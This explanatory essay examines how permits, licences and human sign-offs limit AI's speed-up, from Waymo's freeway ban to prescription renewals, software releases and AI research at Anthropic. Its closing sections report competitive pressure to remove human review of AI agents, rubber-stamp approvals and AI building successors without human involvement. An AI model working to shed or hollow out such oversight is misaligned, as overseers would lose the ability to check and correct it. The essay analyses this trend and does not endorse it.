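### The freeway ban

In November 2026 the DMV used its power to restrict Waymo's permit. On 5 November three driverless Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and it stopped carrying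 passengers on freeways in other states too.

Waymo had already tried to fix the fault before the California DMV banned its cars from freeways. The cars drove into freeway construction zones in the spring, so Waymo paused freeway rides in May and recalled the fleet in June. It resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

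Waymo's general record is better than these incidents suggest. The Los Angeles Times found that its crashes per million miles are falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. A low average crash rate doesn't protect road workers when the software fails to recognize a construction zone, and the DMV addressed that danger while leaving the cars on city streets. The DMV can also suspend a company's driverless permits. Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, could charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco at night from June 2022, and in August 2023 the CPUC extended this to the whole city at all hours. Less than three months later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later gave up on the service.

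### A robot in a private warehouse

A machine that stays on private property needs none of these permits. The DMV's testing rules defined testing as operating an autonomous vehicle "on public roads" (California DMV (2020)), so they didn't cover a driverless cart that moves boxes inside a warehouse. The owner decides whether to buy the cart and where it may go, and can switch it on without approval from any federal agency.

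A robot's owner still has duties to the people who work near it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules apply, such as those on guarding dangerous machinery. Employers must also keep the workplace free of recognized serious hazards. OSHA usually checks compliance in an inspection or after an accident. In the European Union, manufacturers must assess a machine's safety and declare that it meets the legal requirements before selling it.

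The owner's consent is enough to run a robot cart inside a warehouse because the owner controls who enters. Workers know about the robot, and the owner can train them, paint lanes on the floor or fence the robot off. Pedestrians haven't agreed to share the street with a robotaxi and can't easily avoid it. If the owner sends the cart across a public road to another building, the state's vehicle rules may apply.

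### Rules that require a person

Some safety rules require a human, no matter how good the machine is. OSHA requires a "competent person" to inspect a trench on a building site each day before work starts, after every rainstorm, and as needed during the shift. A competent person is someone who can identify the hazards and has the authority to correct them promptly. If they see signs of a possible cave-in, the workers must leave the trench until it is safe.

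The competent person who inspects a trench doesn't need a state licence, only the knowledge and the employer's authority. An AI system could watch the trench through cameras between inspections and warn of cracks that the inspector missed. It could not replace the inspector, even if tests showed that it noticed more, because the rule is written for a person who can order workers out and be blamed for failing to. The employer could also let the system stop work, but would still need a competent person.

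The Federal Aviation Administration requires at least two pilots on American airliners, although the autopilot flies most of a typical trip. European manufacturers have been interested in letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. A 2025 study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that this could not yet be shown to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Pilots check each other's actions, and one can take over if the other falls ill, so airlines would need equipment that does both jobs reliably before a regulator could sensibly change the rule.

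### People as AI's hands

An AI system that can't get a permit for a machine could ask a person to do the work instead. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, described how this might work on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He said that physical movement is a small part of most work, perhaps 10%, and that wages mostly pay for knowledge and judgement. If AI could supply those cheaply, workers would be "more valuable for their hands than their heads". Someone with no training could wear a smartphone on a headset, and the AI system would use it to see and hear the job and talk them through each movement. Shulman thinks that if office workers did the same, the supply of manual labour in a rich country could increase about tenfold.

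In his account, this stage is temporary. The workers would build robots, and once there were about as many robots as people, human manual labor would lose most of its value.

Shulman's argument about production also has a consequence for permits. A robot that repairs roofs might need approval in every city where it works, while a roofer wearing an AI headset is already allowed on the roof. The AI system mostly gives the roofer advice, which anyone may follow.

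In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman expects some governments to allow rapid construction because the profits would be enormous, as Dubai has done on a smaller scale, and others to follow for fear of falling behind economically and militarily. Regulation has held back nuclear power in many countries, but he argues that one country that allowed nuclear power could not supply the whole world with electricity, whereas one that allowed an AI-run robot industry could keep expanding it. This argument is stronger for factories than for services, because a permissive country can export robots but can't repair a roof in Chicago without sending a person or a robot there.

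### A trial with 153 beginners

Shulman's argument assumes that a beginner can do skilled work with good enough instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught either group the laboratory work, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

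Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). With only nine completions, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction.

Other results slightly favoured AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in that task was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group also tended to get further into the tasks they did not finish.

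After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without AI. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

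The trial is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The interval is wide even for the models tested, and its upper end is not a limit on how much better models could help. The tested models often gave wrong answers in one task, and newer models may do so less often. The participants also typed questions and uploaded photographs on laptops, without the continuous spoken guidance that Shulman imagines. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to move one's hands. If so, a system that watched the user and corrected each movement might help much more than a chatbot did, or the user might still need practice that no instructions can replace. Only a new trial with live guidance could show which is true.

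In the laboratory trial, as in the Oxford trial of medical advice, the model's knowledge did not fully transfer to the people using it. The researchers let every participant into a fully equipped laboratory, which removed an obstacle that Shulman's workers would face. Elsewhere, a laboratory's owner decides who may enter and can turn away a beginner, even one with an excellent chatbot.

### Licences for the person who follows the advice

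Using AI doesn't exempt anyone from the licence their work requires. For gas and electrical work, whether a licence is required varies with whose home it is.

In Great Britain, a business or self-employed person may work on gas appliances and pipes only if they are on the Gas Safe Register. A company that sent untrained workers to fit boilers with an AI guiding them through headsets would break the law even if every boiler worked. It could give the headsets to registered engineers, who might finish sooner or make fewer mistakes. The regulations also forbid anyone to work on a gas fitting, even their own, unless they are competent to do so, and a householder following a chatbot's instructions for the first time would have trouble showing that they were.

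Electrical rules let people do more of the work themselves. In England, people may install a new circuit in their own home, but they have to notify building control, the service that checks building work. They don't have to notify it if a registered electrician does the job. Many American states let homeowners wire the house they live in if they get a permit and pass an inspection. Doing the same work for a customer normally requires a licence. California exempts jobs that cost less than $1,000, need no building permit and involve no employees, so an unlicensed handyman with a chatbot may replace a neighbour's light fitting but not rewire the kitchen.

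Much physical work, such as painting, gardening, assembling furniture or packing boxes, needs no licence, so AI can direct anyone the customer or employer lets in to do it. An employer who uses AI to direct workers is still responsible for their safety.

Where a licence is required, the person doing the work or their employer is usually responsible for the result, and may find it hard to recover losses from the maker of a general chatbot. An electrical inspector checks the finished wiring and doesn't ask who explained how to install it. The inspection often has to happen before the walls are closed, because neither a licence nor a good explanation shows whether someone tightened the connections.

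## Estimating how much the line limits AI's effect

An electrician who works twice as fast with an AI headset still has to wait for the inspector before closing the wall. If the wait is longer than the wiring job, the headset hardly changes when the owner can use the kitchen. The same is true of any work that mixes steps AI can speed up with steps that need authorization. Anyone who knows roughly how long each step takes can estimate how much faster the whole job could get.

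### A prescription renewal in four steps

1. List the steps of the work and how long each takes now.
2. Mark those that need formal authorization, such as a prescriber's signature, a judge's decision or an employer's approval.
3. Find out how many items a person can clear in a day at each marked step.
4. Work out how long the whole would take if AI sped up all the other steps.

Suppose a clinic spends 20 minutes of staff time on each renewal request, and AI does the unmarked steps 20 times as fast. The 20 minutes is illustrative, and a clinic would need to time its own staff to get a real figure.

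| Step | Minutes now | Needs authorization? | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the patient about readings and side effects | 7 | No | 0.35 |
| Check the record for tests and other medicines | 6 | No | 0.30 |
| Draft the order and the note | 4 | No | 0.20 |
| Prescriber reads, decides and signs | 3 | Yes | 3.00 |
| Total | 20 | | 3.85 |

The clinic would finish a request about 5.2 times as fast, even though AI is 20 times as fast at most of the work. The prescriber's three minutes would rise from 15% of the total time to 78%. A prescriber with an hour a day for renewals can sign 20, and a clinic with 50 requests a day needs two and a half hours of a prescriber's time, however good its software is.

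The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / (g + (1 − g) / s)

where g is the share of the original time that goes to steps behind the line and s is the speed-up on everything else. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the steps behind the line still take g and the others now take (1 − g) / s. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors.

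| Share of time behind the line (g) | AI 5 times as fast | AI 20 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Ceiling (1/g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

When g is 30%, raising the AI system's speed-up from 20 to 100 only raises the overall speed-up from 3.0 to 3.3. Cutting g to 10% more than doubles the overall speed-up.

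The formula assumes that the authorized step takes as long as before, but it could take more or less time. A prescriber who no longer talks to the patient may need five minutes to check the draft against the record, which would lower the clinic's speed-up from 5.2 to 3.4. A prescriber who signs in 30 seconds without reading would raise it to 14.8. In this example, how carefully the prescriber checks the draft affects the speed-up more than any likely improvement in the AI system would.

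The result also depends on whose time one counts. A patient cares about days, so if the request waits two days in the prescriber's queue, saving 16 minutes of staff time makes no difference to them. The formula works for both staff minutes and calendar days, but g can be 15% by one measure and over 95% by the other.

The estimate covers only work that people were already doing. When a chatbot helps someone bring a lawsuit they would otherwise have dropped, it adds a lawsuit but doesn't make any lawsuit move faster.

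### How much work is behind the line

Nobody seems to have published a direct measure of how many tasks the law reserves for authorized people. The nearest official statistic is the number of workers who hold a licence. In 2025, 21.6% of employed Americans, or about 35 million, held one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*.

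| Occupations | Share with a licence, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 71.3% |
| Legal | 59.8% |
| Education, training and library | 48.3% |
| Construction and extraction | 16.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 8.9% |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.4% |
| All | 21.6% |

These figures overstate g because a licensed person does many things that need no licence. Nurses write notes, and lawyers spend hours reading documents. Some people also hold a credential that their current job doesn't require. The LMI Institute's *Professional Certifications and Licenses Increase Earnings and Reduce Unemployment, New Data Shows* gives 84.4% as the share of workers whose job requires a licence or certification. This must be a share of credential holders, since only 24.1% of employed people had a credential in 2018, the year of the data. If so, about one holder in six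 did not need theirs for their job.

In other ways the figures understate g. A paralegal counts as unlicensed, although a lawyer has to answer for the paralegal's work. A survey of workers also leaves out licences held by employers, such as a bank's, and the passwords, spending limits and internal approvals that stop unlicensed employees from acting alone.

A rough calculation shows how much licences alone might limit AI's effect. If licensed workers spent 30% of their time on acts that only they may perform, those acts would fill about 6% of all American working time. At 70%, they would fill about 15%. Even infinitely fast AI could do the country's existing work at most 15 times as fast in the first case and 7 times as fast in the second. Measured gains are far below both figures, so something other than licences must be limiting them.

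Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, divides work differently, into execution, which produces something, such as a draft or a calculation, and evaluation, which judges whether something is correct or fit for use. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a language model to score all 19,265 task descriptions in O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, with high scores for execution and low scores for evaluation. The average execution share was 0.68 across 798 occupations and 0.62 across the 400 white-collar ones.

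If people had to do all the evaluation and AI did the rest instantly, white-collar work could become at most about 2.6 times as fast. But evaluation is a poor proxy for work that requires authorization. Gan's scheme counts surgery, which only surgeons may perform, as execution, and proofreading, which needs no authorization, as evaluation.

Gan also scored whether a leading language model with the usual tools could do each task to a professional standard, regardless of whether that would be lawful or licensed. The scores averaged 0.36 for all occupations and 0.49 for white-collar ones. If these are read as shares of working time, the speedup from AI could be at most about 1.6 and 2.0 times, even without authorization rules. On that reading, AI's current abilities limit its effect more than those rules do.

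These numbers are rough. They are scores for tasks rather than hours, and they give small and large occupations equal weight. When four people checked the execution scores on a sample of 200 tasks, their scores differed from one another by an average of 24 points out of 100, although the model's scores followed the average of the four fairly closely (a correlation of 0.81).

Access to a company's systems is even harder to count than licences. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models judge whether AI could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. Some tasks passed only if the AI system had additional software, deeper integration into the company's systems or internal data. An influential 2023 index gives such tasks half credit. The new index counts fewer workers as exposed to AI than the old one when both give half credit,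 but more when neither gives any. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle the right weight. The right weight for estimating g depends on the period in question, because an employer can withhold access for years and then grant it in an afternoon.

### Medicine and law

Utah's pilots allow a rough estimate of how much physician time AI could save. In the first months of the Doctronic pilot, the AI system escalated 28% of renewal requests to a physician. Suppose each escalated case or check takes a physician as long as a renewal took by hand. Physicians then save no time while they review every request. If they eventually checked only a 10% sample of the other 72%, they would spend 35% of the original time and could handle 2.8 times as many requests.

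Those figures apply to simple renewals of familiar drugs. A new diagnosis needs more of a physician's time.

Within law, g varies so much that an average for the profession would be of little use. A lawyer who spends ten hours on a contract, one of them on final review, has a g of 10%. If AI did the other nine hours of work 20 times as fast, the contract could take about an hour and a half. A licensed lawyer is also in charge of a lawsuit, but there the scarce person is the judge. In a lawsuit that lasts a year, the two sides might spend two months drafting, with the rest going to the court's calendar and the deadlines for replies. AI that drafts 20 times as fast would shorten the case to about ten months, an overall speed-up of 1.2.

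### Software

Few programmers need a licence, so software is the best place to see how fast work goes when the law hardly restricts it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before most people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

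| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The formula gives a speed-up of 1.3 if 64% of the work did not get faster, using commits to measure the speed-up on the rest, or 76% using lines of code. The fit is loose because the number of releases doesn't measure time. Still, both shares are about ten times the 6.4% of computing workers who hold a licence.

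Some of that time does go to authorization, since many projects require a colleague's approval before a pull request becomes part of the product. The rest goes to deciding what to build and to putting the pieces together. Demirer and colleagues estimate how easily additional code can replace this human effort, using an elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, and their estimate is 0.25, which is close to that. With an elasticity σ below 1, even unlimited code raises the output of the next stage by no more than a factor of

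(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, the limit is about 1.26. The time formula gives a ceiling of 2 for a process that is half behind the line, because it assumes that people spend the hours they save on the slower steps. The limit of 1.26 applies if they don't.

The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025 in most of the four marketplaces in the study. It rose sharply in Apple's App Store, even though Apple reviews each app before listing it. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where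 the gains may be larger.

### AI research

In the United States nobody needs a licence to develop an AI model, so the authorization that matters here is mostly the company's own. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" is the fourth level on an automation scale from zero to five, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least at the level below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and none was fully autonomous.

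Anthropic measured its own work using internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced. The 26% figure describes who does the tasks and doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff to assess how much the company's AI research and development had accelerated. It estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the change, and tentatively attributes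 about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

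In informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were accurate, and progress were 1.9 times as fast, about 48% of the research process would not have sped up at all. The maximum speedup would then be about 2.1 times, and Anthropic would almost have reached it. Yet METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Employees may be overestimating their gains, or the share that hasn't sped up may be shrinking as agents take over more of the steps.

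Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* arrives at a similar share by guesswork. Redwood, which works on AI safety, thinks that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, and says another group's model puts the figure at about eight times. By the formula, these guesses imply that 38% and 43% of the process, respectively, does not speed up. Thomas Kwa of METR applies the same logic to code. If half of researchers' time went to other work that nothing can replace, faster coding can at most double the amount of code, unless people write code they don't need. Some of his colleagues disagree.

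Human review is part of what remains slow. It has become Anthropic's constraint as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for a human. Making Claude twice as fast would therefore shorten a session by only about 10%, while removing the wait would shorten it by about 80%. A company in a race has an obvious reason to remove the wait. Software already does the first check on agents' actions at Anthropic, and according to Mint it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August.

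### Whether institutions set the pace

The estimates for the different kinds of work rest on very different evidence, but they can be put side by side.

| Work | Overall speed-up | Share of time that did not speed up | Who or what holds the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contract (invented example) | 6.9 | 10% | The lawyer who reviews it |
| A Utah renewal, physician's time (projection) | 2.8 | 35% | Physicians, for escalated cases and samples |
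| AI research at Anthropic (from METR's estimate and staff polls) | 1.9 | about 48% | Reviewers, experiments and decisions |
| Software releases (from Demirer and colleagues) | 1.3 | 64–76% | Developers and reviewers |
| A lawsuit (invented example) | 1.2 | 83% | The court and the deadlines |

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that institutions limit how quickly AI has an effect. They argue that whatever AI can do, its use can spread no faster than people and organizations adapt. They expect adoption to be especially slow in work where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners first had to redesign them.

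Gan's model assumes, without testing it, that some evaluation stays with humans however capable AI becomes, because they can't fully delegate certification, liability and ownership of a judgement. Gan adds that this limit could tighten. People may learn to judge work by first doing it, so if AI takes over beginners' work, fewer of them will become good reviewers. In Gan's illustrative scenario, which nobody can test yet, half of the eventual decline in senior reviewers happens about two decades after the first smaller group of beginners was due to become senior.

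The opposite position is that AI can mostly have its effect despite the line. In Carl Shulman's example of workers with headsets, people who already have permission to be somewhere carry out an AI system's advice. Pistillo and colleagues describe another case, inside AI companies. When AI does most of a process, each further step that people hand over speeds it up more than the last one did, so keeping a human step means giving up more and more speed. They expect competition to push companies into giving up those steps, and say that the companies expect AI to develop its successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. Companies can also keep a human approval step but let the person approve without reading. Outside companies, an agent with a shopper's login can place orders under the shopper's name.

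The two positions disagree most about what happens when more work arrives than the authorized people can handle. Either the work waits, or people check less of it. Gan gives a formula for the share that still gets checked if nothing waits:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V / (κ × G)

Here m is the share of checking that software can do mechanically, V is the reviewers' capacity, κ is the effort one item needs and G is the number of items. If software can do 20% of the checking and reviewers have time for half of the rest, 60% of the checking gets done. If the number of items doubles and the reviewers' capacity stays the same, that figure falls to 40%.

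Companies have tended to reduce the share of work that people check when they set the rule themselves. The software company that doubled its output moved much of its reviewing to AI tools, and Anthropic uses software to choose the few records of agents' work that people read. States have kept control longer where they issue a permit. In Utah, physicians were still approving every prescription renewal a year after the pilot agreement, and California took Waymo off its freeways. But public bodies can also check less, as the patent examiners did when they were hurried.

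The number of plaintiffs without lawyers in federal courts almost doubled within a few years although the rules on who may sue did not change, which is evidence against the view that institutions set the pace. Defenders of that view can reply that judges dismissed most of those cases, though settlements also rose. AI research is stronger evidence against it. If METR is right, the companies that build AI are speeding up under their own rules, with no outside body that could slow them down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety.

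The evidence from software is hard to reconcile with the view that AI goes around the line. No licence stops developers from releasing 17 times as much as before, and they have all the advice and credentials they need, yet releases rose by only 30% and people didn't use new apps more. The laboratory trial also counts against this view, because beginners with good advice and full access to the equipment showed no clear gain. So do Gan's employment data, in which white-collar occupations with more execution grew more slowly than others in every period since 2012, with no clear change in the pattern after 2022. Supporters can reasonably answer that Gan's data end in 2025, before most companies had capable agents, and that the laboratory trial used models from that year, but both answers rest on effects that nobody has yet measured.

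Employers or regulators could get better evidence by recording how many minutes each approval takes and what share of items nobody reads, before and after AI is introduced. If both numbers stay the same while the queue grows, institutions are limiting the pace of work. If the minutes fall and the unread share rises, approval is still required but does little to limit AI's effect. Utah could collect both figures when Doctronic's physicians stop approving renewals in advance, and compare them with the number of renewals that a second, independent physician would have held back.
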